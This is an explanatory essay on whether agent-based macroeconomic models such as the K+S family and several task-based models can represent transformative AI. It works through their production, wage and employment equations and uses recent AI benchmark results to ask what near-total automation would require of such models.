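# Whether agent-based macroeconomic models can represent transformative AI

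## What agent-based economic models are, and what transformative AI would ask of them

An agent-based macroeconomic model is a computer simulation of a whole economy. It contains many separate households and firms, often with banks, a government and a central bank, each with its own rules of behaviour. These agents hire, trade, borrow and go bankrupt. The model calculates national output, employment and inflation by aggregating what they do, much as a statistical office does for a real economy. Economists use such models to study growth, business cycles and financial crises, and to test policies on tax, banking and wages. Some central banks keep one alongside their older models.

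Most agent-based macroeconomic models simulate an economy in which people do the work, earn the wages and buy the goods, and in which technology improves in small steps. Transformative AI means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution or larger. It would disrupt all of these conditions. Whether an agent-based model can represent the resulting economy depends on how the model works and on what "represent" means.

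### How a simulated economy runs

The method has roots in games on grids. *Agent-Based Modeling*, a history by the Santa Fe Institute, which helped develop the method in the 1980s, describes the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which *Scientific American* presented in 1970. Squares on a board live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. A year later the economist Thomas Schelling put two groups of people on a similar board and gave each person a slight preference for neighbours of their own kind. The groups end up in segregated neighbourhoods, even though no policy forces them apart. Modellers use the term "emergent property" for a result like this, which belongs to the whole system and which no single actor intended.

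A macroeconomic version has more kinds of agent and more variables. Each agent has some numbers that change over time, such as a household's savings or a firm's debt, and others that stay fixed, such as the share of income a household spends. A few numbers, such as tax rates, apply to the whole economy. The modeller sets the starting values, and the program then runs in time steps, which may represent days, quarters or years. In each step, some or all of the agents apply their rules to the information available to them, typically about their own past and the agents they deal with. A firm might plan to produce what it sold last quarter plus a reserve. A bank might rank loan applicants by net worth relative to sales and lend in that order until its funds run out. At the end of the step, the program sums or averages the results, and the next step starts from there.

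The agents' rules are deliberately simple. Standard macroeconomic models assume that households and firms understand how the economy works and choose the best plan accordingly. The modeller then looks for the prices at which all the plans are compatible. Agent-based modellers don't assume this understanding. Their firms guess, often wrongly, so goods go unsold, people who want jobs fail to find them, and banks collapse. This is much of the models' appeal for studying a turbulent economic transition, when plans are especially likely to clash. The drawback is that nobody can work out a model's behaviour with pen and paper, so the only way to learn what it does is to run it.

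Chance affects many events in a simulation, such as whether a research project succeeds or which suppliers a firm hears about, so two runs from the same starting values diverge. Modellers therefore repeat the simulation many times with fresh random draws, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation, and report a distribution for each quantity, such as average growth and how widely it varied. They then change the starting values and the fixed numbers and repeat the batch. To test a policy, they change a tax rate, for example, then run another batch and compare the two distributions.

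### One period in the K+S model

The "Schumpeter meeting Keynes" (K+S) family of models is a detailed example of how agent-based macroeconomic models work. *Schumpeter meeting Keynes* (Dosi, Fagiolo and Roventini, 2010) combines two traditions that economists usually keep separate. Joseph Schumpeter's tradition explains long-run growth by the innovations of competing firms, while John Maynard Keynes's explains booms and slumps by how much people and firms spend. In the paper's simulations, the factors that drive demand and those that drive technology both affect short-run fluctuations and long-run growth.

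The basic model has two industries. One makes machines, and the other uses machines and workers to make a consumer good. The model also has a fixed supply of labour and a government that collects taxes and pays unemployment benefit. Later versions add banks, a central bank and a labour market in which individual workers apply to individual firms. Each period has seven steps.

1. Machine makers do research. Each spends a fraction of its past sales on researchers, who try to invent a better machine or a cheaper way of building one, or to copy a competitor. A better machine is one with which a worker produces more, so progress in the model means higher labour productivity, or output per worker.
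2. Machine makers advertise. They send a brochure with the price and productivity of their machine to existing customers and to a random sample of possible new ones.
3. Consumer-goods firms make their plans. From recent demand and their stock of unsold goods they work out how much to produce. They decide whether to add machines or replace old ones, choose a supplier from the brochures they have seen, and place their orders.
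4. Firms in both industries hire the workers that their plans require and start producing.
5. The market for consumer goods opens. Buyers know only part of what is on offer, so market share drifts gradually towards firms that charge less and leave fewer customers unserved.
6. Firms that have lost nearly all their customers or run out of money leave, and new firms, smaller on average, take their places.
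7. The machines that firms ordered earlier in the period arrive and join their buyers' equipment, ready for the next round.

The program then adds up output, investment and employment. Wages move with average productivity, consumer prices and unemployment, and households spend what they receive in wages and benefits. A wage is therefore both a cost to the firm that pays it and a source of sales for every firm in the economy. The model's builders consider this double role one of its defining features, and it is one of the parts of the model that near-total automation would affect most.

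K+S firms set prices by adding a percentage, called the mark-up, to their unit cost. If a unit costs €10 to make and the mark-up is 20 per cent, the price is €12. When wages are the only cost, workers receive €10 of the €12 and the firm keeps €2 as profit. The labour share is the same ratio of wages to income for a whole country, the fraction of national income that workers receive as wages.

How labour's share of costs changes when machines become cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines and the elasticity is 0.5, firms use about 5 per cent more machines per worker. This is too little to offset the higher wages, so labour's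 share of costs rises. With an elasticity of 2, firms use about 20 per cent more machines per worker, and labour's share falls. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output, as a shortage of drivers does in a haulage company with plenty of lorries.

The last two terms, stock-flow consistency and closure, concern bookkeeping. A model is stock-flow consistent if every payment in it is someone's receipt and every debt is someone's asset. When a firm pays €100 in wages, its bank balance falls by €100 and its workers' balances rise by €100. Closure is the modeller's choice of which quantity adjusts so that spending equals output. If bakers produce 100 loaves and households want only 90, the price can fall until the last ten sell, or the bakers can keep the ten in stock and bake fewer next time. The K+S model works the second way, which is how weak spending leads to unemployment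 in it. The choice would matter a great deal in an economy that could produce far more than its households could afford.

### What counts as transformative AI, and how near it is

Definitions of transformative AI are based on either its capabilities or its effects. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) define it by its capabilities, as a suite of algorithms that would let machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, unaided, and that would fully automate labour "if implemented". They also quote Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition, which describes the effect as a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

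AI can be highly capable before it has much effect on the economy. A country might have software that can do nearly everything and still employ most of its people for years while companies reorganise their work. Growiec and Prettner note that a general-purpose technology can leave productivity flat or even falling for a long time before the gains arrive. A modeller should therefore treat AI's capability as an input to the simulation and its economic effect as an output.

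The forecasts that Growiec and Prettner collect put the arrival of transformative AI between 2027 and 2047. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of current AI capabilities by testing AI systems on 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI system receives the original brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

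In October 2025 the best AI system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Fable 5.2, was released on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives its score as 41.3 per cent, about double that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

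That is a very large change in thirteen months, but 41.3 per cent should not be used in a simulation as the automated share, the fraction of tasks that machines or software do without human labour. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people, and their collection covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. A project also contains many tasks, so an AI system may complete most of the tasks in a project that it fails. AI systems have done less well on other tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

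### Three demands on a model

A model of transformative AI would have to represent near-total automation, AI systems that act in the economy on their own account, and very fast growth. These are best considered separately, because a model may handle one but not another.

Near-total automation means that machines and software do almost all tasks and human labour is a very small input. Growiec and Prettner argue that people and machines, which have mostly complemented each other so far, become substitutes once machines can do every essential task, and that people then keep their jobs only where they are cheaper than the machine. The K+S model seems poorly suited to an economy with hardly any workers, because it measures progress as output per worker and draws consumer spending from wages and from benefits tied to wages.

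AI systems become economic actors when they take over decisions as well as tasks, such as setting prices, placing orders and choosing investments. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push firms to hand over these decisions. A firm that does so cuts its costs and gains customers, and rivals that would rather keep human managers come under pressure to follow because human decisions are slower by orders of magnitude. Agent-based modellers defend their rules of thumb with evidence from sources such as studies of business practice and laboratory experiments, but this evidence is about how humans and human-run companies behave. Software can also run in any number of identical copies, so a thousand simulated firms that all use the same program to make decisions are hardly a thousand separate actors.

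Growiec and Prettner think that output could eventually grow almost as fast as compute, the processing capacity on which AI systems run. They estimate that compute grows by 20 to 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the historical growth rate of the world economy. They argue that an economy can keep adding computers and robots per person, while the number of brains per person is fixed. If machines substitute for labour well enough, which requires an elasticity of substitution somewhere above one, accumulating machines is enough to sustain growth even without new inventions. The argument makes the strong assumption that energy and other hardware never run short. At 3 per cent a year an economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 25 per cent in about three. A simulated firm that expects next quarter's sales to equal last quarter's would underestimate them only slightly at 3 per cent annual growth,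 but by more than 5 per cent every quarter at 25 per cent.

Any of these could happen without the others. For example, an energy shortage could limit growth in an economy that had automated almost everything, and software could run purchasing departments while people still did most of the work.

### Three senses of "represent"

To say that a model can represent transformative AI may mean that the modeller can enter the scenario as an assumption, that the model's own dynamics can produce it, or that the model's output is evidence about the world. Every part of an agent-based model, from its account of production to its spending rules, has to be assessed in all three senses, and the results often differ.

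The easiest task is to enter the scenario as an assumption. A modeller sets the labour needed per unit of output close to zero, or makes productivity grow by 25 per cent a year, and checks that the program still runs and returns sensible figures. Even this can fail. For example, a wage rule that responds to unemployment has little useful input when almost nobody has a job or looks for one. Some assumptions cannot be entered at all, such as an AI system that earns and spends an income, which the basic K+S model cannot represent.

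It is harder for a model to reach near-total automation through its own dynamics. The simulation would have to start from something like the present economy and get there through the research, investment and competition of the simulated firms, without outside intervention. The standard K+S model has no obvious way to do this. Its machine makers discover machines that raise output per worker, but only within limits the modeller sets beforehand, and every machine still needs a worker.

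Treating the output as evidence means claiming that we can learn something about real wages from a collapse in simulated ones. Agent-based modellers usually support such claims by showing that their model reproduces stylised facts, which are regularities in the data of many economies, but there are no data from a fully automated economy to reproduce. Even for a familiar phenomenon, a model can reproduce a pattern without establishing what caused it in the real world. On Schelling's board, mild preferences alone are enough to produce segregation. But redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, could have produced much the same map in a real city, and running the model again would not reveal which of the two was at work.

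## How the models represent technical progress and production

A few short equations in K+S require a worker for every machine. They also determine how fast technology can improve, who improves it and what can limit output. Several newer agent-based models let machines take over tasks entirely, which is closer to what most people mean by automation, but each has its own barrier to a fully automated economy.

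### From a research budget to a new machine

Two numbers, A and B, describe a machine maker's technology. A is the output per worker of a consumer-goods firm that uses the machine, and B is the number of machines that each worker in the maker's own factory produces. If the wage is w, the labour for one unit of the consumer good costs w/A and the labour for one machine costs w/B. In the 2010 version by Dosi and colleagues, the maker adds a mark-up of 4 per cent, so the machine sells for 1.04 × w/B.

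The maker's research budget for improving A and B is 4 per cent of its previous period's sales, and its researchers earn the market wage. Half of the budget goes to innovation and half to imitation, except that a firm with the best technology has nobody to copy and puts everything into innovation. The innovation budget gives the firm a chance of a discovery:

chance of a discovery = 1 − e^(−0.3 × innovation budget)

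Here e is about 2.718, and the budget is in the model's own units of money. A budget of 1 gives a 26 per cent chance, a budget of 5 gives 78 per cent and a budget of 10 gives 95 per cent. Beyond that, extra money makes little difference, because a firm can make at most one discovery per period.

For each discovery, the program randomly draws one percentage change for A and another for B from a Beta distribution. Here the distribution is a bell-shaped curve with published limits of −15 and +15 per cent. It is symmetric around zero, so half of the draws for A correspond to a machine that is worse for its users than the current one. About one draw in 28 exceeds +10 per cent, and about one in 2,800 exceeds +14 per cent. A larger budget makes draws more frequent but does not change the distribution.

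The chance of a successful imitation follows the same formula. A firm that succeeds copies the A and B of a competitor, most likely one whose technology is already similar to its own. When Dosi and colleagues switched off imitation and moved the whole research budget to innovation, average growth didn't change, which surprised them.

The maker then compares its current machine with whatever it has discovered or copied. For each, it adds the machine's price to three times the labour cost per unit that a customer would have with it, and it manufactures the one with the lowest total. The three comes from the customers' own replacement rule. A consumer-goods firm scraps an old machine if the saving in labour costs would pay for a new one within three periods:

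price of new machine ÷ (old labour cost per unit − new labour cost per unit) ≤ 3

Suppose the wage is €100, an old machine has an A of 10 and a new one has an A of 11.5. The labour cost per unit falls from €10 to €8.70, a saving of €1.30. If the maker's B is 30, the new machine costs €3.47 and pays for itself in about 2.7 periods, so the firm buys it. Firms also scrap any machine older than 20 periods, whatever its productivity.

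If the wage in this example doubles to €200, the saving doubles to €2.61, but the price of the machine also doubles, to €6.93, because the maker's only cost is labour. The payback time is still 2.7 periods. Because the wage cancels out of the rule, its level has no direct effect on which machines firms replace in the basic K+S model. Firms would go on replacing machines to save labour even if wages fell almost to zero. In the real world, by contrast, expensive labour is one of the main reasons to automate.

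With the published settings, output grows by an average of 2.54 per cent per period, and without innovation it doesn't grow at all. Dosi and colleagues also shifted the bulk of the Beta distribution without changing its limits. Growth was 3.15 per cent when they shifted it towards the upper limit and 1.95 per cent when they shifted it towards the lower one. Another rule caps how quickly a firm can add machines, based on investment data from real firms. Growth faster than anything in that data would require changing this cap as well as the odds of discovery.

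### Why labour demand never reaches zero

The number of workers that a consumer-goods firm needs follows directly from A:

workers = output ÷ A

A firm with an A of 10 needs 100 workers to make 1,000 units. The best possible draw raises A to 11.5, and the firm then needs 87 workers for the same output. If output stays at 1,000 units, each further best draw cuts the number of workers needed by another 13 per cent. Five best draws in a row leave 50 workers, and ten leave 25. It takes 22 to cut labour per unit of output by more than 95 per cent, which leaves 4.6 workers. After 44, the firm needs 0.2 workers.

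No number of draws reduces the labour required to zero, because output divided by any finite productivity is more than zero. Wider limits on the draws wouldn't change this. The model's definition allows an upper limit as high as +100 per cent. Five draws at that limit would be enough to cut labour by 95 per cent, but each would only halve the labour that remained.

A 95 per cent cut in labour per unit of output is routine in the K+S model. At growth of 2.54 per cent per period, output per worker rises twentyfold in about 118 periods, and Dosi and colleagues measured growth over 600. Output grows about four-million-fold over such a run, nearly all of it from higher output per worker, because the labour force is fixed. Labour per unit of output almost vanishes, but unemployment averaged 10.7 per cent because production and demand grew along with productivity. Whether households could keep buying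 so much depends on wages and benefits. But a modeller who only raises A is simulating a very rich economy of workers, not near-total automation.

Research also requires human workers. A machine maker's sales are proportional to the wages of its production staff, and it spends a fixed share of those sales on researchers' wages. If sales and wages are steady, the machine industry employs one researcher for every 24 production workers. If a modeller cuts the industry's production workforce to almost nothing, its research staff therefore falls to almost nothing too. The equations do not include AI systems that do research, although such systems are one of the main reasons to expect very fast growth.

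In the K+S model, output can be limited by weak demand, lack of credit, or a shortage of workers or machines. Firms buy no materials or components from each other, and the model has no energy or compute. Machines are made with labour alone and sold at a mark-up. If A and B both rise twentyfold, the labour needed per unit of output falls to a twentieth at every stage of production, and nothing else becomes scarce. In a real automated economy, electricity, chips and raw materials would probably replace labour as the inputs that limit output.

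Later K+S models have built extensively on this core. In *Technological paradigms, labour creation and destruction in a multi-sector agent-based model*, Dosi, Pereira and colleagues (2021) introduced new technologies that give rise to new sectors, creating some jobs and destroying others. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) analyses a variant in which firms switch between ways of forecasting demand, while machine makers still innovate and imitate to supply better machines.

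### Machines that take over tasks

Higher labour productivity and a higher automated share can look the same in the statistics. If a product takes ten one-hour tasks, a tool that doubles the worker's speed at every task cuts the labour from ten hours to five, and so does a machine that does five of the tasks on its own. Output per worker doubles in both cases. But a second doubling of speed cuts the labour only to two and a half hours, while a second machine that does the other five tasks cuts it to zero.

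A task-based model can represent this difference because it has a separate entry for each task and for who or what does it. Dawid and Neugart (2022), in *Effects of technological change and automation on industry structure and (wage-)inequality*, simulated a single industry in which every firm must carry out the same 11 tasks, numbered from 10 to 20 in order of difficulty. The firm assigns each task to one worker or one machine. Its output is the product of the 11 results:

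output = result of task 10 × result of task 11 × … × result of task 20

The tasks are complements, so a poor result on one lowers the value of all the others. Within each task, a machine can completely replace a worker.

Both workers and machines are more productive on harder tasks, but workers' productivity rises faster with difficulty. With the published parameters, a machine's productivity is 1.49 on task 10 and 1.54 on task 20, while a fully skilled worker's is 1.46 and 1.70. Machines are better only at the two easiest tasks, but the simulated firms end up giving them the six easiest because a machine costs less than a worker. Each firm estimates its profit for every possible dividing line between easier tasks done by machines and harder tasks done by workers, then plans for the most profitable one. It bases the estimate on the previous period's wages and machine rents, so labour costs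 affect automation, which they don't in the basic K+S model. Before any experiment, workers do about 45 per cent of the tasks and receive about 62 per cent of the industry's income.

Dawid and Neugart then compared a 2 per cent rise in the average productivity of machines with an equal rise for workers. In the first case, firms moved tasks from workers to machines and the labour share fell, and in the second the opposite happened. Output rose in both cases, but more in the second. On a task near the dividing line, a machine is cheaper but less productive than a worker, so a firm that hands the task to a machine lowers its costs but also gives up some output.

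This is good evidence that "2 per cent more productive" doesn't sufficiently describe a technology, but it is weaker evidence about whole economies. Dawid and Neugart kept consumers' spending on the industry constant to study production alone, and each improvement happened once, at a time they chose. The simulated firms decide how much of the available technology to use, but they don't invent any.

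### Crews and bottlenecks

Other task-based models make it harder to replace one kind of work with another. Fierro, Caiani and Russo (2022), in *Automation, Job Polarisation, and Structural Change*, modelled an economy with manufacturing and personal services, and with workers of low, middle and high skill. In the early version that Fierro, in *Three Essays in Agent-Based Macroeconomics*, sets out in full, each machine comes with a fixed crew. The type of machine determines how many workers it needs and what share of them must have each level of skill:

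output = productivity × the smallest of (low-skilled workers ÷ their required share, middle-skilled workers ÷ theirs, high-skilled workers ÷ theirs)

Suppose a machine needs ten workers: five low-skilled, three middle-skilled and two high-skilled. If the firm can find only one high-skilled worker, it can produce only half as much, however many low- and middle-skilled workers it hires. Machines and workers aren't substitutes here. Automation means a new type of machine that needs fewer workers, with a larger share of them high-skilled and a smaller share low-skilled. The thesis imposes this change on manufacturing from outside, while in the published model technical change arises within the simulation.

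This version of automation is in some ways closer to the K+S model than to Dawid and Neugart's. In the equation, the number of workers needed to run a machine can fall ever closer to zero, but the equation cannot represent a machine that needs no workers.

Bordot and Lorentz (2021), in *Automation and labor market polarization in an evolutionary model with heterogeneous workers*, do allow machines to take over single tasks, but inside jobs that remain. Each firm needs six kinds of job, from management to production and transport, in fixed proportions. Each job in turn consists of several tasks, and its most labour-intensive task determines how much labour the whole job needs:

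labour needed per unit for a job = the largest labour requirement among its tasks

If a machine takes over a task, that task's labour requirement drops close to zero. Take a job with three tasks that need 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 workers per unit of output. The job needs 0.5 workers per unit, because its requirement equals that of its largest task. Automating only the two smaller tasks therefore saves no labour. Automating the largest reduces the requirement to 0.3, automating the next reduces it to 0.2, and automating the last reduces it almost to zero. A firm in this model could automate two-thirds of a job's tasks with no change in its wage bill, then eliminate nearly all of the job's labour by automating the remaining task. This may be more realistic than a smooth decline for AI that gets better at one task after another. It also means that the automated share of tasks alone is a poor guide to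 how many people a firm employs.

Firms in this model direct their research at the task that costs them most in wages. If a skill is plentiful and therefore cheap, they leave the tasks that use it to people, even when those tasks would be easy to automate.

All three models were built to study inequality. In Dawid and Neugart's simulations, better machines made wages slightly more equal, but Fierro and colleagues found that jobs shifted towards both ends of the skill range, and Bordot and Lorentz found higher wage inequality.

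### What stops automation short

In Dawid and Neugart's model, the production equations would allow a firm to operate without workers. With the published parameters, such a firm would make about 96 units of output, compared with 141 for one that divides the tasks between workers and machines in the usual way. However, the planning rule requires a firm to set the line between machine and human tasks no higher than just below task 20, so it always plans to give at least the hardest task to a person. A machine does that task only if the firm fails to fill the vacancy.

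Better machines wouldn't remove this obstacle. After six improvements of the size that Dawid and Neugart tested, a machine would outperform a fully skilled worker on every task, but the firm would still advertise for someone to do task 20. A modeller could easily fix this by adding full automation to the firm's list of options. Until then, a simulation in which people keep some of the work doesn't show that they would keep it under transformative AI, because the simulated firms can't plan to produce without workers.

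Fierro's model rules out automation in entire sectors. Service firms and machine makers use only labour, so their automated share is zero whatever happens in manufacturing. This strongly affects the results. When Fierro and colleagues automate manufacturing, activity shifts to personal services, where low-skilled people find jobs. The design follows evidence about industrial robots and is a reasonable simplification for them. But transformative AI would by definition also do most service work, so the sector that takes in displaced workers in the simulation would be shedding workers too.

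Bordot and Lorentz put a ceiling on machines' ability. An index measures how capable machines are at each task, and every successful research project can raise it by a random percentage. The variance of that percentage is a constant times the distance between the index and 7, the highest skill a human can reach in the model. In the main automation scenario, the constant is 0.1, so the variance is 0.4 when the index is at 3, 0.1 at 6 and 0.01 at 6.9. Progress therefore becomes very slow as machines approach the best human performance, which is the opposite of what many people expect from AI. This slowdown results from the formula rather than from the behavior of the simulated firms.

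Progress also depends on human engineers. Each firm spends up to 8.15 per cent of its sales on hiring them, within what its past profits allow, and its chance of success rises with the number it recruits. Engineers can't switch to production, and if too few apply, the firm does less research. As in the K+S model, people produce automation, so a shortage of qualified people slows it.

In Bordot and Lorentz's simulations, 40 per cent of people had jobs at the end of the scenario with automation, compared with 62 per cent without automation and 47 per cent with about half as many automated tasks. Bordot and Lorentz attribute the difference to skill mismatch. In their account, firms automate different tasks, their skill requirements drift apart, and people who lose one job no longer qualify for another. Mismatch may not be the whole explanation, because labour productivity was also 64 per cent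 higher with automation, which reduces the number of workers needed for a given output. Whatever the cause, employment fell much less than it would under near-total automation. Even in jobs where machines do almost everything, Bordot and Lorentz describe a worker who stays on to check that the process runs properly.

The models also differ in what it costs to use a machine. Bordot and Lorentz's model has no separate input for machines, so once a firm has automated a task, performing it costs almost nothing, and a fully automated firm would have almost no costs. In Fierro's thesis, manufacturers buy their machines from producers that use only labour, as in the K+S model. Dawid and Neugart's firms rent their machines, and the rent rises with the number in use across the industry. If every firm automates another task at once, machines become more expensive for all of them, and some tasks may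 be cheaper to leave to people. This is the closest any of these models comes to representing a shortage of compute. However, a firm willing to pay the rent can always get another machine, and none of the production equations includes energy, chips or raw materials.

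## Wages, jobs and household spending when little human work is left

A firm that can produce without workers still needs customers, and in the K+S model nearly all of them live on wages or unemployment benefits. No household lives on dividends, because firms keep their profits or spend them on machines and research.

Workers' spending from wages and benefits therefore supports firms' sales, and those sales support jobs. In the multi-sector version of the model, Dosi and colleagues set the benefit at 40 per cent of the average wage, and workers eventually spend everything they receive. If a worker earning the average wage of €100 loses her job and gets €40 in benefit, other firms lose €60 of sales, and some of them then lay off workers too. The benefit slows this spiral because unemployed workers still have some income to spend.

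Two simplified calculations show how the loop affects the labour share and employment. Both assume identical firms that sell everything they make and base their prices on current wage costs.

### Higher productivity, same labour share

Suppose a firm pays a wage w, each worker produces A units, and the firm adds a mark-up μ to its unit labour cost:

price = (1 + μ) × w/A

labour share of sales = (w/A) ÷ price = 1/(1 + μ)

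With a fixed mark-up, productivity (A) does not affect workers' share of sales. If the daily wage is €100, A is 10 and the mark-up is 25 per cent, a unit costs €10 to make and sells for €12.50, so workers receive 80 per cent of sales. If A rises to 1,000, a unit costs 10 cents to make and sells for 12.5 cents, and workers still receive 80 per cent. A day's wage then buys 800 units instead of 8.

For the labour share to fall to 5 per cent, the mark-up would have to be 1,900 per cent, so that a unit with €10 of wages in it sold for €200. Mark-ups in the K+S model are far lower. Consumer-goods firms in the multi-sector version start with a mark-up of 20 per cent, and the average in the simulations is 39 per cent, which gives a labour share of 72 per cent. Even the highest mark-up from 100 runs, 75 per cent, leaves workers with 57 per cent of sales.

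A modeller could set the mark-up to 1,900 per cent, but the model would then represent an economy of extreme monopolists rather than an automated one. Unit costs in the K+S model include only labour, so all the money that no longer went to workers would have to appear as mark-up. In a real automated firm, much of that money would pay for electricity, chips, software licences and the machines themselves.

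### How many people have jobs

The calculation for employment needs three more assumptions: firms invest nothing, nobody spends any profits, and households spend all their wages and benefits at once. Let e be the fraction of the labour force with a job and φ the benefit as a fraction of the wage. Per member of the labour force, firms' sales are (1 + μ) × w × e, and households spend w × e in wages and φ × w × (1 − e) in benefits. Sales must equal spending, so

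μ × e = φ × (1 − e)

e = φ/(μ + φ)

Productivity cancels out again. If every worker becomes twice as productive, prices halve, households buy twice as much with the same money, and firms need just as many workers as before. This helps explain how output per worker can grow enormously over a K+S simulation without mass unemployment.

With a benefit of 40 per cent of the wage, the two formulas give these results:

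| Mark-up | Labour share of sales | Share of labour force with a job |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 62% |
| 39% | 72% | 51% |
| 75% | 57% | 35% |
| 1,900% | 5% | 2% |

Employment falls from the top of the table to the bottom because a smaller share of each sale goes to people who will spend it. The machines are no better in the last row than in the first. A lower benefit has a similar effect. At a mark-up of 25 per cent, only 5 per cent of people have jobs if the benefit is 1.3 per cent of the wage. People are out of work here because hardly anyone can afford the goods, and production still needs the few who work as much as before. A simulation with 5 per cent employment may therefore show a very deep slump unrelated to automation.

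The formula also implies a financing problem. Its left-hand side, μ × e, is firms' profits in units of the wage, and its right-hand side is the cost of the benefits, so profits must equal the benefit bill. Dosi and colleagues tax profits at 10 per cent, which would leave the government in this simplified economy to borrow the other 90 per cent of the bill. With a mark-up of 25 per cent, it would run a deficit of 18 per cent of sales in every period, which no government could sustain for long, and firms would accumulate a matching amount of idle money.

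### How the K+S model departs from these results

Investment makes the biggest difference. When a firm buys a machine, it returns some of its profit to the loop, because the machine maker pays wages too. If firms spend a fraction s of their profits, the employment formula becomes

e = φ/((1 − s) × μ + φ)

With the benefit at 40 per cent and the mark-up at 25 per cent, employment rises from 62 to 76 per cent if firms spend half their profits, and reaches 100 per cent if they spend them all. Unemployment averages 7 per cent in the multi-sector simulations, and for this formula to match that at a 39 per cent mark-up, firms would have to spend about 92 per cent of their profits. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that jobs in the K+S model depend heavily on firms' willingness to keep buying machines.

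A K+S firm's willingness to invest depends on its sales. It usually forecasts demand from its average sales over the last four periods, and it expands only if it expects to sell more than its current machines can produce. Falling sales therefore reduce investment just when other spending is weak. Firms also invest when more productive machines lead them to scrap old ones early, and these orders create work for machine makers. In an automated economy, firms would still order machines, but the orders would create work only if people built them.

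Variable mark-ups matter less because a firm raises its mark-up only slightly when it gains market share. If its share grows by 10 per cent, a mark-up of 20 per cent becomes 20.08 per cent. A firm could dominate its industry and still have a mark-up far below 1,900 per cent.

The wage rules affect total spending less than one might expect. In the multi-sector version, firms with above-average profits pay out a fifth of their after-tax profit as bonuses, but these add only about 4 per cent to the wage bill. Firms calculate prices from wages, so a general wage rise raises prices and leaves workers' share of sales unchanged. Differences in pay between workers matter more because they determine which goods sell.

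### When new products replace lost jobs

Technology can also create jobs through new products. Dosi and colleagues used the multi-sector model to find out when these jobs make up for the ones that better machines destroy.

Each period has a 3 per cent chance that a new generation of machines becomes possible. These machines are up to 10 per cent more productive than the best existing ones, and once a machine maker has mastered them, a new industry producing luxury goods may appear. Industries that make basic goods appear and disappear independently of the new machines. Workers spend on basic goods first. Those with incomes above the median put the excess towards luxuries, which are durable and sold only in whole units, so these workers often have to save for several periods to buy one.

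New goods create jobs because they take more stages to make, and each stage needs both machines and workers. Dosi and colleagues call the number of stages "complexity". The labour in a product depends on its stages divided by output per worker at each stage:

labour per unit = number of stages ÷ output per worker at each stage

If a four-stage product replaces a two-stage one while output per worker doubles, labour per unit doesn't change. With the published settings, a new basic good takes on average about a third more stages than existing basic goods, and a new luxury good about two-thirds more. Better machines can add further stages. No new good takes fewer stages than the average in its category, so the model has a steady source of extra work by assumption.

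Dosi and colleagues ran the model 100 times with 250,000 workers over 500 periods, and averaged the results from period 101 onwards. Output and productivity both grew by about 2.6 per cent per period. Unemployment averaged 7 per cent, and the economy was at full employment about 40 per cent of the time. But the runs differed widely, and unemployment in the worst one was 55 per cent.

These simulations use what Dosi and colleagues call a Fordist labour market, which they compare to Western economies between the Second World War and the late 1970s. Wages follow average productivity in full, and firms dismiss workers only when making losses. In *A complexity view on the future of work*, Dosi, Pereira and colleagues (2022) report average unemployment of 22 per cent in a "Competitive" labour market, which represents the more flexible arrangements that followed. This is about three times the rate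 in the Fordist market.

Incomes in the Competitive version are more unequal, and only the top fifth of earners can save enough to buy many luxury goods. The industries that need the most labour per unit therefore have too few customers. Machine makers also produce fewer radical innovations, so fewer new industries appear. In the published comparison, Dosi and colleagues conclude that better machines then tend to eliminate more jobs than new products create.

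The comparison is good evidence that the distribution of income can determine whether workers displaced by technology find new jobs, at least in an economy that still needs human workers. It doesn't support a general claim that new products will replace the jobs lost to automation. The extra stages create work because people have to operate the machines in each one. If AI systems and robots ran the new stages too, a more complex product would need more machines, energy and compute, but no more workers. Dosi and colleagues suggest studying falling complexity, for example through miniaturisation, as one possible route to a jobless economy.

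In the 2022 paper, Dosi and colleagues also test how sensitive unemployment is to the model's 93 parameters and starting values. They fit a statistical approximation to a sample of runs and use it to estimate how much each one contributes to the variation in unemployment. The intensity of competition between firms in an industry ranks first, with an index of 0.225, and the upper limit on improvements to machines ranks fifth, with 0.095. They conclude that market concentration affects unemployment far more than technology does.

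This roughly matches the simplified formula, in which employment depends on mark-ups and benefits, not on productivity. But we can learn little about transformative AI from it, because Dosi and colleagues kept every parameter within what they considered an empirically reasonable range, and no setting of these parameters removes workers from production. The approximation is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval for unemployment of −13 to 40 per cent at the model's normal settings.

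### Borrowing to keep up spending

Workers in the multi-sector model can't borrow, but real households that lose their income may keep spending for some time by taking on debt. *Technological unemployment and income inequality* (Carvalho and Di Guilmi, 2020) builds a stock-flow consistent model around this possibility. The model contains many different households but treats all firms as a single sector. Demand determines output, which stays below what the available machines could produce.

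All workers, employed or not, follow the same consumption rule, so an unemployed person may borrow to spend more than an employed one. Households repay their debts before saving, and the more they owe, the less they consume. Credit therefore supports demand when technology first displaces workers but reduces it later.

In the simulations, technological unemployment can destabilise the economy, and a larger profit share worsens the damage that inequality does to growth and the business cycle. Unemployment benefit reduces income inequality more than anything else does. Carvalho and Di Guilmi set no limit on the government's budget, but they find that when public debt grows large, the economy collapses before the debt gets out of control. How well a policy works depends strongly on household behaviour and institutions.

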